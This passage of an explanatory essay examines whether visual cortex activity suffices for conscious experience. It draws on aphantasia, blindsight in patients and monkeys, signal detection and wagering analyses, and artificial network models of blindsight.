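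Melvyn Goodale, who helped to develop the distinction between vision for perception and vision for action, and Adrian Owen draw a harsher conclusion. According to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, they argue that both theories survived failed predictions because their core claims are too vague or flexible to be decisively refuted. They would rather build new theories from careful experiments. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson is about measurement. The same prefrontal signal, for example, can bear on several theories at once.

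### Visual activity without images

Aphantasia tests the theories in another way, because trying to imagine something produces visual activity without matching input from the eyes. About 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, which means they report no voluntary imagery. They still know what things look like and can correctly say, for example, whether strawberries or cherries are a darker red. If activity in the visual cortex were enough for a mental image, people with aphantasia should lack that activity when they try to imagine something.

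Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people with and without aphantasia while they tried to imagine simple patterns. In both groups, activity in V1 revealed which pattern a person was trying to imagine. A model fitted to these signals could therefore identify the pattern but not whether the person had an image. In a press release distributed by Medianet (2025), co-author Joel Pearson suggests that people with aphantasia have images "of a sort" that are "too weak or distorted to become conscious". PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* points out that the researchers did not track eye movements during the scans, so small movements might have contributed to the signals.

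A much smaller study, *Aphantasia*, included three people with the condition and one without. It also reports that activity in early visual cortex revealed the tilt of stripes that participants saw, remembered or tried to imagine. Arrows showed them which tilt to imagine, so the response to the arrows could have contributed to the result.

Even if the signals are real, they may not be images. In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue that unconscious imagery should produce activity similar to that produced when the same person sees the pattern. In people who can form images, a classifier trained on activity from seeing patterns can identify which one a person is imagining. Chang and colleagues found that this did not work for people with aphantasia. Their V1 activity may instead carry other information about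 the pattern, such as its tilt in a more abstract form.

This disagreement affects what aphantasia can show about the theories. If people with aphantasia have the same visual representation as everyone else but no experience of it, then the representation is not enough to produce experience. If their representation is different, having the right one might still be enough. In the review *Aphantasia and the mechanisms of visual mental imagery*, Bartolomeo (2026) favours the view that people born with aphantasia have visual representations but impaired access to them.

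Jianghao Liu, a co-author of the objection to unconscious imagery, has proposed a model of how visual activity could occur without an image. Liu's *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia* (2026) describes three processes. When someone tries to imagine the red ball, generation reactivates features such as its colour and curved edge, integration binds them into something like a seen object, and amplification strengthens the result until it becomes available to consciousness. In aphantasia, generation works but integration and amplification are impaired. Liu links this impairment to altered communication between the fusiform gyrus and attention networks in the frontal and parietal lobes. Detailed brain scans in Liu (2025), *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia*, support this link, showing that activity in a fusiform region was less closely coupled with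 frontal and parietal activity in people with aphantasia.

The model is still a theoretical proposal, and weaker coupling could be an effect of having no image rather than the cause. If Liu is right, though, some of the theories need more detail. The signals in V1 presumably come back from later areas, so Lamme would have to explain why this feedback does not produce an image. He could say that the signals travel back without setting up a full loop. Workspace theory fits the amplification stage fairly well, since the brain could broadcast knowledge about the ball without broadcasting a picture of it. Liu also concludes that attention appears necessary but not sufficient for conscious imagery. Prinz could accept this only if the features do not form a middle-level representation before attention acts on them.

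## Blindsight after damage to V1

Some people with aphantasia report no image even though activity in their V1 reveals what they are trying to imagine. Damage to V1 allows a different test, of whether activity in the extrastriate cortex is enough for conscious sight. The extrastriate cortex often survives the damage and still receives some signals from the eyes. If a person can use those signals while seeing nothing, then activity there is not always enough.

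V1 on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual scene, so damage on the left makes a person blind on the right, a condition called hemianopia. Doctors map the blind area by flashing small lights in different places while the person looks straight ahead and presses a button whenever they see one. People with blindsight rarely or never press the button for lights in the blind area, yet they respond correctly to things there when they have to guess.

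### DB, GY and TN

The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues coined the word "blindsight" in 1974 to describe the abilities of a patient known as DB, who had lost V1 on the right side and reported seeing nothing on his left. Weiskrantz recalled in The Psychologist that they tested DB by forced choice, as researchers have to do with animals. DB had to pick one of the offered answers even when he felt he was guessing. He could reach for targets, tell lines of different tilt apart and distinguish an X from an O. According to Scientific American, the results astonished him because he had thought his guesses were random.

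DB could tell an X from an O, but probably by the tilt of the lines rather than by their shape. When Weiskrantz later used figures whose parts had matching tilts, DB's answers fell to chance, and he could not distinguish a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. How much of V1 he had lost is also uncertain, because metal clips in his brain prevent an accurate scan. Some sight returned to the upper part of his blind area in 1976, but Trevethan and colleagues found the whole left half of his visual field blind again in 2003. They tested him only in the lower part, which had never recovered.

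Most of the detailed evidence comes from GY, who lost nearly all of his left V1 in a road accident when he was eight. In a 1997 experiment by Robert Kentridge and colleagues, a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which. At two places in his blind area he was right on 98 and 97 per cent of trials, but he reported being aware of the disc on only 65 and 62 per cent.

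The gap can be wider with moving stimuli. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes an experiment in which GY used one pair of keys to report which way a spot had moved and another pair to report whether he had any experience of it. When the researchers reduced the spot's contrast with the background, he reported an experience much less often, but his judgements of direction stayed accurate. He also judged slow movements well while reporting no experience of them.

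TN had lost V1 on both sides, so he had no sighted half of the visual field to rely on. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he walked down a corridor without help and avoided the obstacles in it. Unlike a forced choice, a walk like this cannot be scored against chance, and other researchers dispute how to interpret the case. It is still unusual evidence because many accounts of blindsight claim that patients use information from the blind area only when prompted, and nobody asked TN to guess where each obstacle was.

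Many people with damage to V1 do not show blindsight. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing*, a study of 12 patients with hemianopia, scores on four forced-choice tests ranged from 44 to 55 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Damage in people usually extends beyond V1, and Weiskrantz suggests that this is probably the main reason only a minority show blindsight.

Critics have suggested simpler explanations for the successes. One is that light scatters from the blind area into the sighted one. Experimenters tested this using the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients could not detect a light that fell on the blind spot, although they could detect the same light in the blind area around it. Another explanation is that small islands of V1 survive. One patient did show blindsight only in an island of the visual field about one degree across,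 and a scan showed some remaining V1 tissue. But researchers using an eye tracker found no such islands in GY, and a scan taken while he watched movement in his blind area showed activity in V5 but none in V1.

### Monkeys that located lights and reported none

Experimenters can remove all of V1 in monkeys, which avoids the problem of surviving islands of tissue. Nicholas Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that a monkey called Helen seemed completely blind a year after Weiskrantz removed her V1. Humphrey sat and played with her, and within hours she was taking bits of apple from his hand. By the end of the week she would touch a small lamp when it flashed. After seven years she could run through an arena without hitting obstacles, collecting peanuts on the way.

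Helen's behaviour looks like sight, but she couldn't say whether she saw anything. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested something close to that question in monkeys that had lost V1 on one side but could accurately locate patches of light in the blind half of the scene. They trained the monkeys, using only the sighted half, to respond to a light and to press a separate panel when no light appeared. When a light appeared in the blind half, the monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel.

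The monkey behaves like a person who points to a light but denies seeing it. But pressing the panel means only that the monkey classed the trial with the blanks it had learned about in the sighted half of its visual field. A monkey with a faint, strange impression of a light might also press the panel, because that impression would be more like a blank than like an ordinary light.

*Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* describes a recent experiment that gave mice a similar choice. The mice ran through a virtual scene towards a target on the left or right, or towards a central target if there was none on either side. In earlier studies, rodents without V1 could still detect bold patterns, so researchers had doubted that rodents needed V1 for ordinary vision. When mice could opt out by choosing the central target, those that had lost V1 on one side behaved as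 if blind on the opposite side.

Another study published since 2025, *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two monkeys three to four weeks after the damage. They rarely moved their eyes towards a target in the blind half when it appeared without warning. A cue announcing when it would appear produced more movements, but most were late and began in the wrong direction. The monkeys also tended to look towards the blind area on trials with no target, so many of these movements were not responses to a target. A minority of the late movements did go towards the target's position. This suggests that some usable information survives soon after the damage, but much less than Helen had after years of practice.

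### How signals reach V5, and what stimulating it does

Signals can reach the extrastriate cortex directly from the LGN, or through the superior colliculus and the pulvinar. In 2010 Michael Schmid and colleagues temporarily silenced the LGN in monkeys that had lost V1. This prevented both cortical and behavioural responses to stimuli in the blind area (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022, *The nature of blindsight*). The LGN is therefore necessary for at least this kind of blindsight.

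The colliculus may also contribute to blindsight. Kinoshita and colleagues found that blocking its signals to the pulvinar made two macaques worse at responding to targets in the blind area. In scans of 17 people with damage to V1, all those with blindsight had intact connections between the LGN and V5. Different tasks may depend on different routes, or the routes may work together.

*Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, a larger study since 2025, looked for the damage that removes residual vision, meaning any visual ability that remains in the blind area. It compared brain scans of 39 patients with their scores on up to three tests. The amount of damage to V1 was unrelated to performance, but damage to V5 and neighbouring areas severely impaired performance on all three tests, particularly motion detection. Some patients with an intact V5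 still had no residual vision. Loss of residual vision was most strongly linked to damage to the optic radiation, the fibres that carry signals from the LGN to the cortex. V5 therefore seems necessary for residual vision but not sufficient, presumably because it also needs input. The tests measured performance, so V5 could be necessary for correct answers whether or not the patients experienced anything.

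Researchers can interfere with V5 more directly by holding a magnetic coil against the head. A brief pulse makes neurons under the coil fire, which can disrupt their normal activity or produce an experience. In *Why is "blindsight" blind?*, Silvanto (2015) writes that pulses over extrastriate areas impair blindsight. Activity in these areas therefore helps patients choose correctly.

In 2000 Cowey and Vincent Walsh reported that pulses over V5 on GY's undamaged side made him see moving phosphenes, while pulses over V5 on the damaged side produced none. This suggested that activity in V5 cannot become conscious without V1. But in 2007 Silvanto, Cowey and colleagues stimulated V5 on both sides at once, and GY saw phosphenes in the blind half of his visual field. V1 on the damaged side therefore does not seem necessary for an experience in that half. However, GY still had V1 on the other side,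 and signals could have reached it through connections between the two halves of the brain.

### A cautious standard for "seen"

On the usual interpretation, extrastriate processing guides these patients' choices without any conscious experience. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that their vision is conscious but weak and strange, and that they rarely report it. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* describes a similar argument that sceptics make about unconscious perception in general, which is that people who are unsure whether they saw a very weak stimulus tend to say they did not.

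Signal detection theory shows how this could produce the pattern found in blindsight. It assumes that the sensory evidence a person receives varies randomly from trial to trial, even when the stimulus stays the same. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains the theory's two key quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average evidence from a target and the average evidence from a blank, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying "yes".

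Suppose that the evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 1 on target trials, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity is then 1. Researchers usually measure the criterion from the midpoint between the averages, which here is 0.5. A criterion of 1.5 therefore means that the person says "seen" only when the evidence exceeds 2. On target trials, that is one standard deviation above the average:

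targets reported = share of a normal distribution more than 1 standard deviation above its average = 16%

On blank trials, a threshold of 2 is two standard deviations above the average, so the person wrongly reports a target only about 2 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a target appears in one of two intervals and the person has to choose between them. The best strategy is to pick the interval with more evidence, however little that is, so the criterion no longer matters. The evidence from the target interval is higher by 1 on average. This difference has a standard deviation of √2, because both intervals contribute random variation. The person chooses correctly whenever the difference is above zero:

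correct choices = Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 76%

Φ(0.71) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point 0.71 standard deviations above its mean. The person denies seeing 84 per cent of the targets but chooses the right interval about three times in four, and uses the same kind of evidence for both answers.

GY uses a cautious criterion. In *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), Azzopardi and Cowey found that his criterion was about 1.87 when he had to say whether a target was present, and close to zero in forced choice. A person with a sensitivity of 1 and GY's yes-or-no criterion would report only about 9 per cent of targets. Phillips points out that volunteers with normal vision also become cautious when stimuli are very hard to see, though GY is an extreme case.

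These calculations show that blindsight could arise from a single signal and a cautious criterion, but they don't show whether the signal is conscious. A signal below the criterion could be a faint experience or unconscious activity in V5, and the percentages would be the same either way.

### Static targets and a wandering criterion

A change of criterion alone cannot alter sensitivity, so if the yes-or-no and forced-choice answers come from the same signal, a person's score in one task should predict their score in the other. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's scores agreed in this way for moving targets, but for static ones he was more sensitive in forced choice than his yes-or-no answers predicted.

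Someone who chooses the correct interval 90 per cent of the time should have a sensitivity of about 1.8 in the yes-or-no task. If their yes-or-no answers give a sensitivity of only 1, a high criterion cannot explain the difference. Many researchers concluded that GY had information about static targets that he could use when forced to choose but not when asked whether anything was there. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same mismatch in two macaques that had lost V1 on one side. It did not occur in the sighted half of their visual field, even when the targets were faint.

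Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion for static targets might keep changing. If it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of *s*, the calculated sensitivity falls to

apparent d′ = true d′ / √(1 + *s*²)

With a true sensitivity of 1.8 and *s* at 1.5, the apparent sensitivity is 1. Forced choice avoids this problem because the person only has to compare two intervals. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's answer on one trial influenced his answer on the next, as would be expected if his criterion were unstable.

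Phillips accepts this explanation and suggests that GY has too little everyday experience of using his blind area to settle on a steady criterion. Michel and Lau, in their reply *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, ask why the criterion would then be steady for moving targets. Phillips could answer that GY uses movement in the blind area more often in daily life, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence for this. They suggest that he experiences movement but not static targets, and that experiencing movement gives him something to base his criterion on. Their explanation is also speculative, though it fits GY's reports that he is sometimes aware of movement.

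### Signs of weak experience

If patients are conscious but cautious, changing the question should make them report more. Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed GY the same bright stimulus at many places in his blind area. When told to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever did, but when told to press it if he was aware of something, he responded over large parts of the area. Another patient, EY, was almost completely blind on one side when asked to report seeing a light, but not when asked to report being aware of something.

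More detailed rating scales have a similar effect. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, studied a patient, SL, who first chose between "seen" and "guessed" and later used a four-point scale. According to Phillips, her "guessed" trials corresponded to a mix of "no experience" and "weak experience" on the longer scale, and her answers were no better than chance when she reported no experience. She also reported no experience on 70 to 99 per cent of blank trials, depending on the task, so her reports of weak experience were not random.

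GY's own descriptions also suggest that he had some awareness of the stimuli. He compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". For some faint stimuli, he said his awareness should score "minus one or minus two". Phillips argues that nobody can be less than unaware, and that GY must therefore have been distinguishing degrees of very dim awareness. But GY might only have meant that he was particularly sure he had seen nothing.

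GY could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly when it appeared suddenly, but he dropped to chance when the experimenters uncovered it slowly. With red and blue patches, he was right 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent if he opened his eyes after the patch had appeared. He therefore seems to respond to how strongly a sudden event stands out, which varies with its colour, rather than to the colour itself. The experience Phillips has in mind is thus very unlike ordinary sight through fog, and a person who had only this kind of experience might reasonably say that they saw nothing.

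Expectations could also have made GY more cautious. He had thought of himself as blind on one side since childhood, had taken part in research for decades and had read about his own case. Phillips suggests that he had reasons to avoid describing his experience as seeing. This is plausible, but the effect would be difficult to measure, and the suggestion could be used to dismiss almost any denial he made.

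One experiment seemed to test awareness without relying on reports of it. Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the part of the scene where a striped patch did not appear. At high contrast he wrongly named its actual position 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to name it (64 per cent). They concluded that he could not have been conscious of the patch, because he would have used what he saw to avoid naming its position. But GY may have named whichever place gave the stronger impression, and switched only when he was sure he had seen the patch. With a cautious criterion he would seldom have switched, and the result would have been the same.

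### Michel and Lau's reply

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. They think the case for unconscious vision depends on particular stimuli, such as faint, static or slow ones, for which patients choose accurately but report little or no awareness. In a 2011 study, Persaud and colleagues, including Lau, showed the patient GY weaker stimuli on his sighted side so that he would be equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the sighted side and 3 per cent on the blind side.

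General tiredness or caution cannot explain this difference, because it arose within one person in one experiment. Caution could explain it only if GY applied very different criteria to the two sides, and Michel and Lau cite evidence that people with normal vision are not that flexible. Phillips replies that equal accuracy does not mean equal vision. A colour-blind driver may know that a traffic light means stop from its position, while another driver knows from its colour. GY might likewise use an unfamiliar kind of experience on the blind side and be less willing to call it seeing.

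Michel and Lau also propose that, besides the response criterion that determines when a person says "yes", there is a perceptual criterion that determines when sensory activity produces an experience. This would explain why people don't have faint experiences of elephants all day, even though neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant. After damage to V1, the perceptual criterion might be so high that useful activity stays unconscious. Phillips objects that this adds a second process where one is enough. Michel and Lau answer with experiments in which changes to sensory areas made animals more or less ready to report a stimulus, with little effect on sensitivity. These experiments show that a shift in criterion can begin in sensory processing, but not whether the animals' experience changed.

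The reply's best point is that a feeling that something happened does not explain how a person knows which way it moved. Michel and Lau note that SL scored at chance in four of five tasks although she reported awareness on more than half of the trials, so her awareness often did not include the feature she had to judge. Phillips can explain GY's colour choices, because GY said that red gave a stronger feeling than green, and he could use that difference to choose. It is harder to see how GY could tell from strength alone whether a spot moved up or down. To explain those choices, Phillips has to claim that GY experienced the direction, however faintly.

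Some patients may even have awareness without above-chance performance. Clémentine Garric and colleagues reported in 2019 that half of a group of patients could "feel" stimuli in the blind area but performed at chance in forced choice. Derrien and colleagues, who include Garric, call this "blindsense". It would be a problem for Phillips, who expects awareness and performance to rise and fall together. It is also puzzling, because if the patients' ratings showed when a stimulus was present, the same information should have helped them in a forced choice about its presence. Derrien and colleagues acknowledge that the finding needs confirmation.

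Michel and Lau want researchers to compare conscious and unconscious vision while keeping signal strength or performance equal, and they cite blindsight to show that either can be separated from consciousness. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions this approach even if blindsight is genuine. He compares it with studying the effects of height in people whose bones are equally long. Longer bones are most of what makes someone taller, so the comparison removes much of what the researcher wants to study. A strong signal might similarly be part of ordinary conscious vision, even if damage to V1 sometimes separates the two.

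### Seeing motion without V1

Some patients say they see movement in the blind area. George Riddoch described such cases in 1917 among soldiers wounded in the First World War. They could not see a still object there, but they noticed it when it moved. The leading neurologist Gordon Holmes dismissed the claim, and it received little attention for decades. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (Beyh, Rasche and colleagues, 2023) describes the experience as crude but conscious. *Unveiling the Riddoch phenomenon* discusses the same ability in stroke patients.

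V5 is active when these patients perceive motion in the blind area. According to *A clinico-anatomical dissection of the magnocellular and parvocellular pathways*, signals from very fast movement can reach V5 up to 40 milliseconds before they reach V1 in people with intact brains. This makes it plausible that V5 could support an experience of fast motion without first receiving signals from V1.

GY belongs partly to this group. A team that included Zeki reported in 1993 that GY was clearly conscious of fast movement in his blind area. Weiskrantz was more cautious, because GY had said that he "knew" something had moved but did not see it. In a later experiment by Zeki and Dominic ffytche, GY judged the direction of movement in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks, he either reported awareness and scored above chance or reported none and scored at chance. But in a few blocks, he scored above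 chance while reporting no awareness. The overall pattern supports Phillips, while Michel and Lau have to rely on the few exceptions.

The evidence of awareness is clearer in other patients. In 2011 ffytche and Zeki described two people, GN and FB, who nearly always confidently reported seeing stimuli in the blind area and could draw what they saw. Phillips roughly estimated their criteria at 0.3 and 0.4, much less cautious than GY's. GN said that a blurred disc looked much the same in both halves of the scene.

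These reports are strong evidence that some conscious vision is possible without the corresponding part of V1, if the damage was complete. Silvanto suspects that some of Riddoch's patients had surviving V1 tissue. *A clinico-anatomical dissection* also raises the possibility that damage to V1's input matters more in this syndrome than damage to V1 itself. In that case, V1 might be cut off from the eyes but still able to exchange signals with V5. The effect may also not be specific to motion. According to *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* (2001), researchers have not always checked that their moving and static targets were equally easy for sighted people to detect.

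### Whether extrastriate activity is sufficient

If Michel and Lau are right, the extrastriate cortex can process a stimulus well enough to guide an accurate choice without the person experiencing the feature they are judging. A program that reads the direction of movement from a model of V5 would then reproduce something the brain can do unconsciously. Greater accuracy would not help show that the program sees, because GY's choices were also accurate when he reported no awareness.

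This conclusion applies only to activity that survives damage to V1. Silvanto argues that the surviving responses may be too weak, or too poorly coordinated with the rest of the brain, to become conscious. They may still support a simple comparison within one area, such as whether neurons that prefer leftward motion are firing more than those that prefer rightward motion. Normal extrastriate activity is stronger, and the areas producing it can exchange signals with V1, so it might be enough for conscious sight even if the activity in blindsight is not.

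If Phillips is right, blindsight is not an example of people making correct visual choices without visual experience. The surviving activity would then be enough to give a waking person a faint experience, and V1 would not be necessary for every kind of conscious vision. But the patients still have a thalamus, a frontal cortex and usually one intact V1, so their experience would not show that the extrastriate cortex is sufficient on its own. Zeki goes further in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, saying that activity at each stage of visual processing can become conscious. Riddoch syndrome fits his view but does not establish it, because V5 is never the only active part of the brain.

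Lamme has cited blindsight as evidence for his theory. If conscious vision depends on feedback to V1 in particular, however, people without V1 should not consciously see any movement, and GY sometimes does. Lamme could say that feedback between V5 and other extrastriate areas is enough, but then he would need to explain why it does not make GY aware of slow or faint movement.

Weiskrantz proposed in 1996 that researchers scan a patient who is equally accurate with and without awareness, and look for activity that occurs only with awareness. The 2011 study that matched GY's accuracy on the two sides of his visual field came close to this. It found that awareness was associated with activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, as workspace and higher-order theories would predict. But Phillips points out that the prefrontal difference might reflect how GY judged his experience rather than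 whether he had one.

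## Artificial networks built to reproduce blindsight

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested GY's awareness without asking him what he saw. He had to say where a stimulus had appeared and then bet high or low on his answer, a method called post-decision wagering. With weak stimuli in his blind area, he was right on 74 per cent of trials but bet high on only 18 per cent. With strong ones, he was right on 90 per cent and bet high on 74 per cent. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) show these figures in *Know thyself* beside those of artificial networks they built to behave the same way.

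### Why low bets are surprising

Suppose a high bet wins or loses 5 points and a low bet wins or loses 1. For someone who is right 74 per cent of the time, a high bet gains on average

5 × 0.74 − 5 × 0.26 = 2.4 points,

while a low bet gains 0.48. A person with no idea which answers were right should therefore bet high every time, as long as they knew that most were. Over 100 trials this would earn 240 points. GY's actual bets on the weak stimuli would have earned 72. They also failed to pick out his correct answers, since he was right after 67 per cent of his high bets and 76 per cent of his low ones. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he was not aware that his decisions were correct.

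He may simply have disliked losing. If a loss matters *L* times as much as an equal gain, and *p* is how likely a person thinks they are to be right, the high bet is the better choice only when

*L* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

With a 74 per cent chance of being right, betting low makes sense only if losses matter more than about 2.8 times as much as gains. But someone who feels only 60 per cent sure will bet low if losses matter more than 1.5 times as much, and that person might still have seen the stimulus faintly. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) examines this problem with using wagers to measure awareness.

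If GY was simply cautious, however, the answers he bet high on should have been right more often than the rest, because cautious people save their high bets for the answers they feel surest of. They were not, although he made so few high bets that this could be chance. The 2011 experiment that matched his accuracy on the two sides gives better evidence. He bet high about equally often on both, at 66 and 69 per cent, according to *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026), but the correlation between betting high and being right was 0.52 on the sighted side and 0.30 on the blind side. Michel and Lau argue that a greater fear of losing cannot explain this, because it would have made him bet high less often on the blind side. He seems to have known that he was doing well there, but not as clearly on which trials.

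A correlation of 0.30 still means his bets carried some information. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) makes a related objection to the 2007 analysis, whose statistical test could not allow for bets only partly independent of accuracy.

### A network that bets on another network

Each of Pasquali and colleagues' models has a recognition network and a betting network. The recognition network has three layers and learns to reproduce its input pattern on its output units. Its most active output unit is taken as its answer about where the stimulus is. The betting network has a layer of comparison units, each of which calculates the difference between one input of the recognition network and the matching output. The comparison units feed two more units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet, and the more active one determines the bet.

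For example, suppose there are three possible positions and the stimulus is in the middle. These are invented numbers:

| | Input | Output | Input minus output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 |
| Noisy | 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 |

The middle output is the largest in both cases, so the recognition network answers correctly. But the noisy input leaves larger differences, and the betting network can learn to associate larger differences with mistakes without needing the location of the stimulus.

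The researchers trained 15 of these pairs. While the recognition network learned the positions, the betting network learned to bet high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong. The comparison units needed no training because their connections were fixed. In the test, the networks received either the patterns they had learned or the same patterns with more noise, which stood in for GY's weak stimuli. The researchers could have cut the connections between the two networks instead, but they had explained in an earlier paper, *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness* (2009), that this would be less interesting because the bets would obviously no longer match the accuracy of the answers.

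A bet counts as advantageous if it is high on a correct answer or low on a wrong one. The figures below are percentages, and the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | GY, strong stimuli | Networks, clear patterns | GY, weak stimuli | Networks, noisy patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 80 | 74 | 78.5 |
| High bets | 74 | 55 | 18 | 31 |
| Advantageous bets | 80 | 66 | 32 | 48.5 |
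| Correct after a high bet | 97 | 92 | 67 | 94 |
| Correct after a low bet | 69 | 66 | 76 | 72 |

Noise hardly changed the networks' accuracy but greatly reduced how often they bet high. Only 48.5 per cent of their bets were then advantageous, which Pasquali and colleagues describe as chance. They consider the results a close match to GY's.

The last two rows suggest otherwise. With noisy patterns, the networks were right after 94 per cent of high bets and 72 per cent of low ones, so their bets still distinguished good answers from bad. Half is also the wrong standard for chance when high bets are rare. If the bets had been unrelated to accuracy, the share of advantageous ones would have been

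0.31 × 0.785 + 0.69 × 0.215 = 39%.

The correlation between betting high and being right, calculated from the same counts, fell only from 0.33 to 0.25 in the networks, but from 0.41 to −0.08 in GY. Some of the networks' remaining correlation could come from differences among the 15 pairs, but these figures suggest that noise mainly made the networks bet high less often. Their results resemble those of the person in the objection about losses, who has some idea of when they are right but seldom bets high.

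The model therefore reproduces GY's reluctance to bet in 2007 but not his failure to choose the right answers to bet on. It also does not fit the 2011 results, in which GY was as willing to bet on the blind side as on the sighted one.

The separation also appears outside models of damaged vision. Pasquali and colleagues trained similar networks to tell whether strings of letters followed the rules of an artificial grammar. After brief training with no added noise, the networks classified 72 per cent of the strings correctly, but only 56 per cent of their bets were advantageous. People who learn such a grammar without being told its rules show a similar pattern.

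### A standard left over from before the damage

In the two-network model, the betting network works normally but receives poor input. Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*, instead attribute blindsight to faulty self-assessment. They propose that the brain judges new visual signals against a record of how strong its signals usually are, and that it fails to update this record after damage to V1 changes the signals.

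A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that before the damage the evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 2 on target trials, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the person says "seen" when it exceeds 1. They report 84 per cent of targets. Now suppose that the damage shrinks the whole signal, including its random variation, to a quarter of its size. The target average is now 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the old threshold of 1 is two standard deviations above the average:

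targets reported = share of a normal distribution more than 2 standard deviations above its average = 2%

In a forced choice between two intervals, the person only has to pick the stronger signal. The simulated damage shrinks everything by the same factor, so they are right 92 per cent of the time both before and after it. Real damage also makes stimuli harder to tell apart, but the example shows that a person could deny seeing almost everything and still choose as accurately as before.

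This explains the cautious criterion measured in GY, which the calculations in the previous section assumed. Ko and Lau's simulations reproduced three other features of blindsight, at least qualitatively. Patients' confidence is low, it predicts poorly which answers are right, and they are worse at detecting a stimulus than their forced choices would suggest. An outdated threshold for feeling sure would account for the low confidence, because nearly every answer, right or wrong, would fall below it. Confidence would then be a poor guide to accuracy.

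It is hard to explain why the record stays out of date, because GY had lived with his damage for decades and should have had time to learn what his new signals were like. Ko and Lau suggest that the updating depends on the prefrontal cortex, and that losing V1 disturbs that region from a distance. If so, GY's long experience would not have helped, because the updating itself would be impaired.

Peters, Fesi and colleagues (2017) found in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection* that temporarily interfering with vision through magnetic stimulation can also impair self-assessment. This fits Ko and Lau's theory, since people have no time to adjust their standards to a brief disturbance. But it might fit the two-network model equally well, because the stimulation could simply add noise.

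*From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) offers a third explanation, in which activity stays unconscious when signals coming up from the eyes differ greatly from predictions coming down from higher areas. In blindsight, the upward signals are too weak to form high-level representations, so no predictions come back and the mismatch is large. The theory also needs an account of what guides the patients' correct answers. Low-level signals might be enough for judging the direction of a spot, but they seem less suited to harder judgements.

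### Removing the self-assessment

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, made much the kind of cut that Pasquali and colleagues had avoided. Phua's agents move around a small simulated grid, receive a noisy cue of one of two types, and report its type by going to one of two zones. On half the trials they also give a confidence between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Anything lower counts as declining to bet.

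Each agent chooses its actions based on the contents of a shared memory with four slots, modelled on the global workspace. Its confidence comes from a separate "self-model", which summarises the workspace, the agent's other recurrent activity and the action it is about to take. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that had access to the correct actions, and trained their confidence to predict whether their answers would be right.

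Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros. Across 20 trained agents, average accuracy fell only from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, but confidence no longer tracked accuracy. The probability that an agent was more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance level.

Phua calls the result "synthetic blindsight", but it follows almost entirely from the wiring. The confidence output had no other source of information, so it settled at about 0.54 whatever happened. That is above the threshold for betting, so such an agent would bet on nearly every trial, whereas GY bet low on most of the weak stimuli in 2007. The agent's betting would be closer to GY's in 2011, when he bet willingly on the blind side, although his bets still partly tracked his accuracy.

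Emptying the workspace while leaving the self-model in place also reduced confidence to chance, even though the self-model still had other inputs. The agents then declined to bet on 14 per cent of trials instead of 4 per cent. This result is less trivial, but it is a poorer imitation of blindsight because the agents also need the workspace to choose their answers.

### What a simulated V1 lesion would need

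None of these models contains V1 or a route around it. Pasquali and colleagues use noise to represent the effects of the damage, and Phua's agents lose a part that comes after vision. Deleting V1 from the models of visual cortex described earlier would not produce blindsight either, because the later stages of both Simoncelli and Heeger's model and CORnet get all their input through V1.

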